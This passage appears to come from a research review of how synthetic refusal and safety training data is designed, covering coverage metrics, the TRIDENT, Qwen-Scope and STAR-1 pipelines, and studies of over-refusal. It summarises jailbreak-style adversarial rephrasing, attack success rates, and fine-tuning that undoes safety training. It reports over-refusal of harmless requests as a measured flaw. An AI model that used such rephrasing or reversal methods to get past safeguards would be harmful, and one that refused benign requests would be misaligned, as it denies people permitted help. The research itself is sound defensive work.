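Davidson and colleagues tested two kinds of variety separately. Global variety comes from sampling nodes at every level of the trees, and local variety comes from writing different instructions for the same nodes. The baseline had neither and used only the top level of the trees. Global variety was crucial for increasing the average embedding distance across the whole set, while local variety increased the distance between each example and its ten nearest neighbours.

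They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on up to 512,000 examples for each of several tasks. Each kind of variety fell short on at least one task when used alone. On software vulnerability classification, local variety alone gave much weaker results with 4,000 or 16,000 examples. On law exam questions, global variety alone did no better than the baseline. Using both improved performance on every dataset at every size. None of the tasks was safety training, so these results don't show whether wider coverage makes a model safer. The TRIDENT experiments on refusal data test that directly.

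Harder examples helped only when the teacher could answer them. In school mathematics, training on the most complex 40% of the data gave 10% higher accuracy than training on the least complex 40%. In law, where the teacher scored only 57%, more data improved performance only when the examples were the least complex. Ambiguous safety requests may be similar, because a teacher that often misjudges them will produce many bad replies for that part of the taxonomy.

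Davidson and colleagues also compared samples of 1,000 synthetic examples with samples of real data from the same fields. The real data was sometimes more varied and sometimes less when measured by embedding distance, but it almost always had lower tree coverage. Assuming the trees are comprehensive, they conclude that real datasets miss large parts of their subjects. But measuring tree coverage favours the synthetic data, which was generated from the same trees. A real question on a topic missing from the tree doesn't count as covering that topic.

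The team compared the trees with six taxonomies written by human experts. On average, the trees contained 74% of the experts' entries for factual classifications, such as evolutionary trees, and 78% for conceptual ones, such as types of harm. A model that expanded the tree without the extra steps found only about half of the experts' entries.

Counting examples against a taxonomy can still show a developer what to add. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a set of training data for AI agents with too few examples of certain violations, because the recorded agents rarely committed them. The team added 512 unsafe records, each paired with a matching harmless one. The share of reporting faults among the unsafe records rose 7.9-fold, and some categories appeared for the first time.

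### Every pair of values

A set can cover every topic and still lack important combinations, such as benign requests about weapons. Software testers measure this with t-way coverage, where t is the number of attributes they consider together. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| ÷ |Uᵗ|,

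where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the data and Uᵗ the set of all valid ones.

The refusal set has 20 attribute values and 147 valid pairs of values. Six plans are enough to include all 20 values, so six examples can reach 100% one-way coverage. But each plan contains only ten pairs, so six plans cover at most 60 of the 147 pairs (41%). A similar gap exists in published tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies these tests along nine two-valued dimensions, which gives 144 pairs of values. The tests cover the individual values well, but 19 of the pairs (13.2%) do not appear in any test.

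A covering array is a set of tests that includes every valid t-way combination at least once. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the example of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. Six tests are enough to cover all four joint positions of every pair of switches. This is useful because most software faults involve only a few components. According to *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (2025), testers generally expect pairwise tests to reveal at least 60% of faults, three-way tests about 80% and four-way tests about 95%.

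For the refusal set, the minimum number of plans that covers every valid pair is 27. Each plan contains one pair of domain and form, and 26 such pairs are valid. Code needs one extra plan because it goes with only two domains but must appear with all three intents. Uniform random sampling needs about 100 plans on average just to cover the 26 pairs of domain and form, and about 1,970 to cover all 312 valid plans.

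Finding the smallest array is harder for larger sets. Serra and colleagues note that the pairwise problem with on-off switches is easy, but forbidding some pairs makes it NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *SeqTG* (2026) found that solving for the whole array at once was impractical for large industrial systems, so it solves a series of smaller problems instead. Developers of safety data rarely need the exact minimum. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that build covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

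Recent work with language models mostly uses these designs for testing, not training. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reorders the options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six orders are enough to put any three options in every relative order. For some questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, changed its answer in at least half of the reordered versions. *TCARD* (2026) uses a related design to compare how 15 optional parts of a prompt affect mathematics scores. It uses 21 of the 455 possible prompts that contain exactly three parts, which is too few to include all 105 pairs of parts.

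Testing pairs may teach us a lot about larger combinations in neural networks too. Arif and Hartung (2026) tested image and language classifiers with one or two simultaneous changes to the input. They used the results to predict robustness to three or four changes, with an overall error below 7%.

A single test can reveal a bug, but one benign code request among 10,000 training examples will probably teach a model very little. A covering array ensures only that every listed combination appears at least once, so the developer still has to decide how common each one should be. The effect of frequency is not simple. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that skewed data could improve or worsen performance, and that adding more data did not necessarily cancel the effect.

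Cody and colleagues provide some early evidence on training, from classifiers of handwritten digits. They described each image by its digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dark it was, and its region in a compressed representation. They trained one classifier on 9,000 images rotated by 15 degrees and another on 12,000 images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. In the test set, 1,337 images had at least one pair of values that was missing from the first training set, and 232 had at least one missing from the second. Overall accuracy was 73% for the first classifier and 85% for the second. But the second training set was a third larger and included one of the test angles, so this is weak evidence that coverage caused the improvement.

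A second experiment gave evidence against simply filling gaps in coverage. The team took a classifier trained on upright digits and fine-tuned it on digits rotated by 60 to 90 degrees. Training only on images with uncovered pairs did not help, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample reduced accuracy. Drawing more images from the regions around the uncovered ones did help. Rare combinations may therefore need ordinary examples near them, although this result on digits may not carry over to refusals. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, later found that how well coverage predicts errors depends heavily on the dataset and on how researchers represent it.

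### Features inside a model

The third kind of list comes from a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found one feature for requests about robbery and burglary, another for cheating in exams, and a third for the word "According".

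Feature coverage is the share of relevant internal features activated by a reference dataset that the generated data also activates. In experiments on detecting toxic requests, this share correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's score, while measures based on words, syntax or embeddings correlated only weakly with improvement. Covering more of the missing features improved detection even when the number of synthetic examples stayed at 200. These results may not extend to replying well to toxic requests, which is a different task from detecting them.

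*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, applies the idea to refusal data:

1. A program runs existing safety examples through Qwen3-8B and records which of about 65,000 features in one layer become active.
2. A judge model reads a description of each feature and scores its relevance to safety training. Features with high scores become targets, and those that no existing example activates have priority.
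3. A language model writes a direct request from the description, and then adversarial versions that resemble jailbreaks.
4. A model writes a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is benign.
5. The program runs each request through Qwen3-8B and keeps the example only if the target feature becomes active.

The last step checks an exact condition on a number inside the model. This shows that the feature was active, but not that its description is accurate or that the reply is right.

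The coverage score is the fraction of target features that at least one example activates. The feature-driven data reached 99.74%. Randomly generated safety data with the same budget left a substantial part of the target features uncovered, as did sampling from an existing dataset. But the high score is largely a result of the design, because the pipeline wrote examples for the target features and discarded those that failed to activate them. The report describes coverage as a proxy that does not guarantee better behaviour.

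To measure behaviour, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus various safety sets:

| Added safety data | Attack success rate | Benign requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
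| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

With 8,000 safety examples, the feature-driven mix came close to the accuracy of 120,000 existing ones. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on harmful and benign requests, so it can rise even when one of them falls. The feature-driven mix was more accurate than the random synthetic mix only because it cut refusals of benign requests by 15.5 percentage points, while attacks succeeded 4 points more often.

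The 4-point increase may be chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 prompts of each kind. If so, 4 points is about one standard error, and 15.5 points is about three and a half. The result is good evidence that this data reduced over-refusal, but not that it made the model harder to attack.

### What a list leaves out

None of these scores can show what is missing from the list. Suppose the 27 plans that cover every valid pair in the refusal set all produce requests in English. Neuwinger and colleagues worked in 44 languages. If the developer adds language as a sixth attribute with those 44 values, there are 880 new pairs (44 languages times 20 existing values), and the set covers only 20 of them. Its coverage drops from 100% to 167/1,027, or 16%, although the examples have not changed.

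*Inverting the Shield* (2026) gives a real example of coverage scores differing between two lists. Its system writes test prompts from the clauses of a safety policy, and these prompts covered 100% of the clauses. Their coverage of the prompts in existing safety benchmarks, measured with embeddings, was above 90% for most benchmarks at the loosest of three matching thresholds, and stricter thresholds can only lower it.

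Expert lists have gaps too. For conceptual subjects, Simula's trees missed 22% of the experts' entries but added 94 relevant new ones for every 100 the experts listed. If those additions belong, the experts had only about half of the combined list. Comparing lists from different sources is a practical way to find omissions, but it can't reveal anything that every source missed.

People and models still choose which internal features to count, even though nobody writes the features by hand. Li and colleagues used a language model to select the relevant features and counted only those that appeared in their reference data. They also found that features from Llama-3.1-8B were better targets for training Qwen2-7B than Qwen2's own features, improving toxicity detection by 1.6 to 5.1 points. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the coverage of safety tests with directions inside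 a model, which they derive from a chosen set of harmful prompts. The features found also depend on the training run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can work about equally well without finding the same features, so a dataset that covers 99.74% of one autoencoder's list could cover less of another's.

Filling a gap with synthetic data can also introduce errors that are hard to detect. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* proves, for a simplified linear model, that if real data contains nothing about some aspect of a task, no one can tell from the synthetic labels alone whether they are systematically wrong about it. Suppose a developer has no real benign questions about weapons and asks an overcautious teacher model to write some and answer them. Coverage rises, but the evasive answers teach over-refusal, and the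 developer has no trusted examples to compare them with. Labelled real examples can resolve the uncertainty, so human review is most valuable in the newly covered parts of a set.

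## TRIDENT: testing three kinds of variety in refusal data

Only training experiments can show whether wider coverage makes a model safer. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran several on refusal data. They generated harmful requests that varied in wording, harmful intent and adversarial phrasing (disguising a request so that a model complies), then trained models on sets with less of each kind of variety.

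### How the pipeline works

1. The team starts with 14 harm domains, such as violent crimes, defamation and elections, which it takes from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.
2. An "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B writes scenarios for each domain.
3. The same model invents people who fit each scenario, with jobs, personalities and life histories, and then other people connected to them. For example, a manipulative hacker might lead to a reclusive developer who builds phishing tools.
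4. The model plays each person and writes harmful requests in that person's voice.
5. Llama Guard 3 classifies the requests, and the program keeps only the unsafe ones.
6. The program compares each request with those it has already kept, and drops it if the wording is too similar.
7. GPT-4o-mini writes a reply that names the harmful behaviour, shows empathy and suggests something better.

The result is TRIDENT-Core, with 26,311 pairs of requests and replies. To make a second set, TRIDENT-Edge, the team rephrased each request with six adversarial methods and picked one version at random. That version replaced the original if it got past the defences of Llama-3.1-8B. TRIDENT-Edge has 18,773 pairs.

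The Llama Guard and duplicate checks are hard filters that every request must pass, but Llama Guard can misjudge a request. The duplicate check is exact, but it compares only wording, so two requests for the same thing in different words can both stay. The domains, scenarios, people and rephrasing are meant to add variety, but nothing guarantees how much they add. The pipeline sets no quotas, and a person invented for the elections domain may ask about something else. It also doesn't check the replies, relying instead on GPT-4o-mini to follow the prompt's instruction to keep them safe.

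Llama Guard probably limits the variety too. The team hoped that inventing connected people would lead to requests involving harms outside the 14 domains. But the classifier is built around those domains, so it is likely to rate many of these requests as safe, and the program then drops them. As in the IBM pipeline, this filter also removes the harmless requests.

The finished set, TRIDENT-Core, was still spread more evenly across kinds of harmful intent than the six existing sets the team compared it with. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into 100 kinds, TRIDENT-Core was about as varied as a set with 74 equally common kinds. The other sets were about as varied as sets with 34 to 47.

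### Seven training sets compared

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from each of seven sets. GPT-4o-mini then rated the trained models' replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The harm score is the average rating, and the attack success rate is the share of replies rated 5. The table gives simple averages over the test sets:

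| Training data | Harm score, all seven tests | Attack success, all seven tests | Attack success, three outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| HH-RLHF (written by crowdworkers) | 3.02 | 31.7% | 19.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 2.49 | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| WildChat (real user requests) | 2.44 | 16.6% | 12.7% |
| ATTAQ | 2.21 | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| AART | 2.16 | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| WildBreak (also called WildJailbreak) | 2.17 | 10.4% | 7.3% |
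| TRIDENT-Edge | 1.89 | 7.3% | 6.3% |

TRIDENT-Edge did best on average, but the size of its lead over WildBreak is less clear. The paper reports a 20% reduction in attack success, and a reduction in harm score of 14.29% in the abstract but 13.89% in the text. Calculated from the averages in the table, the reductions are 30% and 13%, respectively.

Some of the tests favour TRIDENT-Edge. EdgeBench consists of requests from TRIDENT-Edge, and the team rephrased two public test sets, XSTest and AdvBench, with adversarial methods that appear in TRIDENT-Edge. Another test set, BaseBench, comes from four of the competing training sets. The three outside tests are HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the Chinese set SC-Safety. On these, TRIDENT-Edge leads WildBreak by only one percentage point. ATTAQ has slightly lower attack success than TRIDENT-Edge on StrongREJECT (7% against 9%) and HarmBench (1% against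 2%), though their harm scores on HarmBench are equal.

The comparison also tests the replies, not only the variety of the requests, because the replies came from different sources. GPT-4o-mini wrote them for five of the seven sets, including TRIDENT-Edge, and then rated the models trained on them, so it may have favoured its own style. HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF kept their original replies and did worst. The comparison is fairer among the five sets with GPT-4o-mini replies.

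Human ratings suggest that TRIDENT-Edge's lead does not come from using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three language-processing professionals rated replies without knowing which model had written them. By their ratings, average attack success was 7.9% for TRIDENT-Edge and 10.0% for WildBreak. But their ratings of some replies differed from GPT-4o-mini's. On EdgeBench, the untuned model's attack success was 41% by the human ratings and 85% by GPT-4o-mini's.

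The training sets also differed in quality. Three professionals graded 50 examples from each set and gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to 48 of TRIDENT's, 28 of WildBreak's and 7 of AART's. TRIDENT-Edge also uses adversarial versions that had got past Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the main test, so it targets that model's known weaknesses. An equally varied set not tailored to that model might help less.

The team partly addressed this by training two other models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On StrongREJECT, attack success for Gemma fell from 66% to 49% with WildBreak and to 18% with TRIDENT-Edge. For Mistral, it fell from 48% to 15% with WildBreak and to 8% with TRIDENT-Edge. On JailbreakV, a collection of adversarial prompts, the two training sets gave attack success rates within two points of each other for both models.

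### Less varied wording

To test wording, Wu and colleagues made two less varied versions of TRIDENT-Core. For one, the uncensored model rewrote the requests in simpler words. For the other, the team selected requests that were similar to one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples of each version and 3,000 of the original:

| Training data | Attack success on HarmBench | Average over seven tests |
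|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 26.9% |
| Simpler words | 20% | 19.0% |
| Similar requests | 18% | 19.1% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 13% | 12.3% |

The varied set did better on every test. With less varied wording, 3,000 examples of safe replies made almost no difference on HarmBench. This is strange because AART and ATTAQ, which score lowest on most of the paper's measures of variety in wording, cut attack success on HarmBench from the same 19% to 2% and 1% in the main comparison.

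So the less varied versions may have had problems besides their wording. Rewriting could have made some requests vague or no longer clearly harmful. Selecting similar requests probably narrowed the topics as well as the words. To isolate the effect of wording, the team would have needed to check that each version still contained requests for the same things, with equally good replies.

AART also did better than TRIDENT-Core. Four test sets appear in both experiments with the same results for the untuned model, and AART had lower attack success on all four. On StrongREJECT, for example, attack success was 10% for AART and 14% for TRIDENT-Core. Only one of the four, BaseBench, includes requests from AART. TRIDENT-Core is more varied than AART in both wording and intent, but that was not enough to produce the safer model.

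### Two harm domains against fourteen

To test variety in harmful intent, the team trained one model on requests from only two domains, violent and non-violent crimes, and another on a random sample from all 14. They used only requests of 20 to 50 tokens to keep the wording comparable. They then tested both models on TRIDENT-Core requests from each domain.

Both models became safer in general. The model trained on two domains did slightly better in those two and worse in the others. The paper shows this result in a chart and gives no exact figures in the text.

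This is probably because the number of examples was limited. If a developer spreads 3,000 examples evenly over 14 domains, each gets about 214. With only two domains, each gets 1,500. The extra examples help in those two, but the model has to generalise from them to the other 12, which it can do only to some extent, because many harmful requests have features in common. Wider coverage therefore makes the model slightly less safe in the domains that a narrower dataset would focus on, and somewhat safer in others.

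This experiment may understate the drawbacks of narrow data. The two chosen domains are very broad. Non-violent crimes, for example, include fraud, theft, smuggling and drug offences. In a plot of the requests by similarity, these two domains spread across the whole plot, while the others formed separate clusters. Training only on defamation and elections might transfer less well.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that find objects in images. A model given safety training on direct harm alone refused 73.4% of requests in a test of bias. One trained on bias alone refused 78.5% in one test of direct harm, but only 25.6% in another. Neither matched the coverage of a model trained on both.

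Changing the order of training may also help with rare harms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts started with a harmful response rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the others. Training in planned stages cut these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The rare categories may have been harder, so the starting gap doesn't prove that having few examples caused it.

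### One kind of adversarial phrasing or several

To test adversarial phrasing, Wu and colleagues took the same underlying requests and made three training sets. Two of them each used a single method of rephrasing, here called A and B. The third used the matching examples from TRIDENT-Edge, which mixes six methods. The table gives attack success rates:

| Test set | Untuned | A only | B only | Mixed |
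|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, rephrased with A | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, rephrased with another of the six | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The biggest gap is on AdvBench, where only the mixed set included the attack method used in the test. This shows that it helps to train on the kind of attack a model will face, but it doesn't show that variety helps against new attacks. DAN and JailbreakV test that better, since other researchers collected them. On those two, the mixed set beat the better single-method set by 5 or 6 points.

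More surprisingly, the mixed set did better on XSTest than the set that used only method A, even though A was the method in the test. Variety may have stopped the model from relying on one pattern. But TRIDENT-Edge is the only set for which the paper describes selecting rephrased requests that got past Llama-3.1-8B. If the single-method sets skipped that step, the mixed set also had harder examples.

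### Retraining on TRIDENT in 2026

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained two newer starting points on the TRIDENT sets. One was Llama-3.1-8B after basic instruction training, and the other was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They used the same training settings for every dataset. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies over six tests, which include both plain and adversarial requests:

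| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 random examples | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 random examples | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 random examples | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 10.1% |

The low rates support the finding that TRIDENT data makes models refuse harmful requests. The gap with WildJailbreak is less informative because that dataset also trains models to answer harmless requests.

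Adversarial phrasing mattered much less here than in the original ablation. With 2,400 examples, TRIDENT-Edge was slightly better than TRIDENT-Core on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen, even on the adversarial tests. This could be because part of the benefit came from choosing phrasings that worked on Llama. But with the full sets, TRIDENT-Edge was also better on Qwen.

Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand examples. Using all of TRIDENT-Core, about 11 times as much data, reduced unsafe replies by only a further 0.6 points on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen. This suggests that generating more examples from the same pipeline soon stops helping. It doesn't show that variety is unimportant, because a random sample already includes many kinds of request.

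The choice of examples can matter when the set is smaller and the training gentler. In another experiment, Li, Yu and colleagues picked 1,200 requests from TRIDENT-Core in several ways and trained the Llama model on each selection. One method repeatedly added the request that activated the most new safety-related features of Llama-3.1-8B per word. The resulting model gave unsafe replies 8.9% of the time on average, compared with 13.1% after random selection.

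But deliberately choosing requests that covered few features gave 13.2%, almost the same as random selection. It should have done clearly worse if coverage alone explained the results. High coverage also helped mostly on adversarial requests. On one benchmark, unsafe replies to adversarial requests fell from 19.7% with random selection to 10.0% with high coverage, while unsafe replies to plain requests fell from 3.5% to 2.2%.

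Maximising coverage without adjusting for length favoured long requests, which activate more features. The resulting model gave unsafe replies to 5.8% of requests in HarmEval, another safety test, compared with 1.7% after random selection.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The original TRIDENT experiments don't show how often the trained models refused harmless requests. The "helpful rate" that Wu and colleagues report is the share of harmful requests that receive a reply without a standard refusal phrase at the start. A reply can count as helpful and still be a refusal. On XSTest, 40% of replies from the model trained on TRIDENT-Edge counted as helpful, but only 3% counted as successful attacks.

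In a separate test, answers to ordinary questions became more helpful after training. But the base model often repeated the question or wrote something unrelated, so almost any training on questions and replies could have improved it.

Later work measured over-refusal directly. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on TRIDENT-Core. The model then refused 55% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 10%. In the 2026 retraining, the Llama models refused 56% to 64% of these requests, whether they were trained on 2,400 TRIDENT examples or the full sets.

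## Small refusal sets: which examples to add and how to word the refusals

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals, even if the data contains nothing harmful. For example, a chat model fine-tuned on school mathematics may start answering dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Developers usually counter this by mixing some safety examples into the new data. A developer who adds only 100 or 200 must choose them carefully and decide how to word the refusals.

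*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that safety tuning takes little data. The team added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained early Llama and Falcon models on the mix. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of them refusals, and the team reviewed them by hand. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer without making them much less capable. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests such as "How can I kill weeds?"

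### Which examples to add

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples help most. They started with 2,483 examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published, and used a classifier to sort them into four types:

- refusals of harmful requests
- safe replies to harmful requests that engage with the request
- refusals of harmless requests
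- helpful replies to harmless requests

Training on refusals of harmless requests teaches a model to over-refuse, even though the whole set is labeled "safe". In one example, the user asks about Kentucky's laws on store robberies, and the reply only warns that robbery is illegal. A plan for this example would break the rule that the reply must help when the intent is benign.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 safety examples, testing one type of example at a time. Refusals of harmful requests made the model safest. A language model then labelled the examples by kind of harm so the team could draw equally from each kind. The table shows how harmful the trained model's replies to 700 harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model trained without safety examples scored 2.37.

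| Examples added | Random choice | Equal numbers per kind of harm | Equal numbers, refusals of harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

At 150 examples, the gap between 1.48 and 1.19 is too large to attribute to chance, given the confidence intervals. On a separate set of adversarial requests, attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time with random choice and 20.4% with the selected refusals. Each criterion's contribution is less clear, because spreading the examples over kinds of harm accounts for 0.16 of the 0.29 improvement at 150 examples but only 0.02 of the 0.25 at 100.

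Adding more examples had a bigger effect than choosing them well. The score was 0.95 with 250 random examples, lower than with 150 selected ones. If the score falls steadily as the number of random examples rises from 150 to 250, about 205 random examples would do as well as the 150 selected ones. With 1,000 examples, how they are chosen hardly matters, partly because that is 40% of the pool, so any two selections share many examples.

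Pham and colleagues present this as a way to stop a model forgetting its refusals, but the starting model in their main experiment probably had few to forget. With 50 random examples, Llama 2 7B scored 2.16, close to the base version of Llama 3 (2.09) and far from the safety-trained version (1.28). The safety-trained version's results are more relevant to forgetting. With 100 examples, it scored 0.83 after random choice and 0.70 after selection, so selection still helped. The abstract also understates the amount of data. It reports a 41% cut in harmfulness from 0.05% extra data, but that cut matches a result with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

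### From half a million requests to a thousand

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) selected examples far more strictly for *STAR-1*, a dataset for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

1. The team collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. People had written some of them, and language models or templates had produced others.
2. A program removed duplicates and near-duplicates by comparing word sequences, word frequencies and embeddings. This left 40,961.
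3. GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more of eight kinds of harm. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 received the written policy for that kind of harm, and wrote its reasoning and a reply.
4. GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three.
5. A program removed examples from the most common kinds of harm and sources until 1,000 remained.

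In the last step, the program scores each example by multiplying the share of the set that has the same kind of harm by the share that comes from the same source. If a kind of harm makes up 30% of the set and a source makes up 20%, an example with both scores 0.06. The program removes the example with the highest score, updates the shares and repeats. It keeps any example for which either share is below average. This trims the largest groups but, like any filter, can't add examples to small ones.

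The team fine-tuned five models that earlier researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The average share of safe replies across four tests rose from 54% to 94%. The smallest model gained the most (54.5 points) and the largest the least (27.7). Average accuracy on mathematics, science and programming fell by 1.1 points, which is small given that a 30-question test makes up a fifth of that average.

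Other training sets did less well. The table gives the average share of safe replies for two of the models:

| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain (an earlier set with written reasoning), 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 pipeline, 1,000 with lower scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
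| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| STAR-1 without the reasoning | 54.1% | 79.2% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added only 4 or 5 points, while choosing examples with higher scores from the STAR-1 pipeline added 9 to 14. Wang and colleagues credit the written reasoning and the strict scoring, and the table supports both. But none of these comparisons tests the balancing step, so they don't show how much the variety of the final 1,000 examples contributed.

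The reasoning also has to suit the model. Ordinary chat models, which answer directly, were safer when trained without it. Llama-8B-Instruct gave safe replies 91.4% of the time after training with the reasoning and 97.7% without it.

### How much safety data is enough

Published recommendations often give the number of safety examples as a share of the training data. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that 10% was enough to preserve a model's safety training during further fine-tuning. Where possible, half of those examples came from "difficult" requests, which the model had answered unsafely. These requests usually made up less than 10% of the pool, so a random sample would have contained few of them.

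But a share that works for one dataset may be wrong for another. In a set of 20,000, 10% would be 2,000 examples, the largest number Bianchi and colleagues tried. The number and quality of the examples probably matter more than their share. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, going from 150 to 250 random examples cut the harmfulness score by 0.53, while going from 500 to 1,000 cut it by only 0.07. Refusals of harmless requests kept rising as the set grew. The later retraining on TRIDENT also brought little benefit beyond the first few thousand examples.

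More safety data can even make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into school mathematics problems. A small number of examples from the Aegis collection cut attack success substantially, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With examples from the BeaverTails collection, safety got worse as their share grew. *DataRx* suggests that the BeaverTails examples were noisy and that the Aegis ones covered too few kinds of risk. A developer should therefore train on sets of several sizes, and stop adding examples when attack success levels off or over-refusal starts to climb.

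### One refusal sentence or ten styles

A refusal set can cover many kinds of harm and still use the same reply for every request, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) predicts that this uniformity makes safety training easier to undo.

Their theory concerns the probability s that a model's reply will be safe. At a given point in the reply, let aᵢ be the probability that the next token is i if the reply turns out safe, bᵢ the same probability if it turns out unsafe, and pᵢ the frequency of that token in the training data. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe replies use different tokens at that point, one training step changes s in proportion to

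s(1 − s) × [−s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ].

The last term is the effect of the training data. The paper calls the first two terms together the rebound. It pushes a mostly safe model back towards unsafe replies and a mostly unsafe one back towards safe replies.

The sum Σ aᵢ² measures how similar the safe replies are in their first token. The sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if there are ten equally common first tokens. For a model that is safe 90% of the time, going from one first token to ten changes the first term from −0.9 to −0.09, so the push away from safety is much weaker.

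To test the prediction, the team wrote four sets of replies to the same harmful requests, from a collection called HEx-PHI:

- one fixed refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences, chosen at random
- safe replies that Qwen3-8B wrote for each request
- the same replies after Qwen3-8B had rewritten them in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then tried to reverse the effect by training the models on either unsafe replies or Alpaca, a general instruction set. Training on Alpaca is closer to what an ordinary developer might do by accident.

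The paper shows the results as curves, averaged over three runs, and gives no exact figures in the text. Models trained on more varied replies reached higher safety. Among models at the same level of safety, those trained on more uniform replies lost it faster, with both unsafe and ordinary data.

This supports the prediction about reversal, but the experiment changed more than the wording. Qwen's replies can give reasons and suggest alternatives, while the fixed sentences do neither. The fairest comparisons are therefore between one sentence and ten, and between Qwen's replies before and after the change of style. The ten sentences also repeat first words. Four begin with "I'm", two with "Sorry" and two with "I", so the squared shares of the first words sum to 0.26, compared with 0.1 for ten different openings. The team also appears to have measured safety on the same requests it used for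 training, so the results are weak evidence about new requests.

The formula also doesn't explain why varied replies led to higher safety in the first place. Once a model has learned the wording, pᵢ equals aᵢ while it trains on the refusals, so the last term becomes Σ aᵢ², which outweighs the rebound. In the simplest case, a model should therefore learn uniform refusals faster than varied ones, and also lose them faster.

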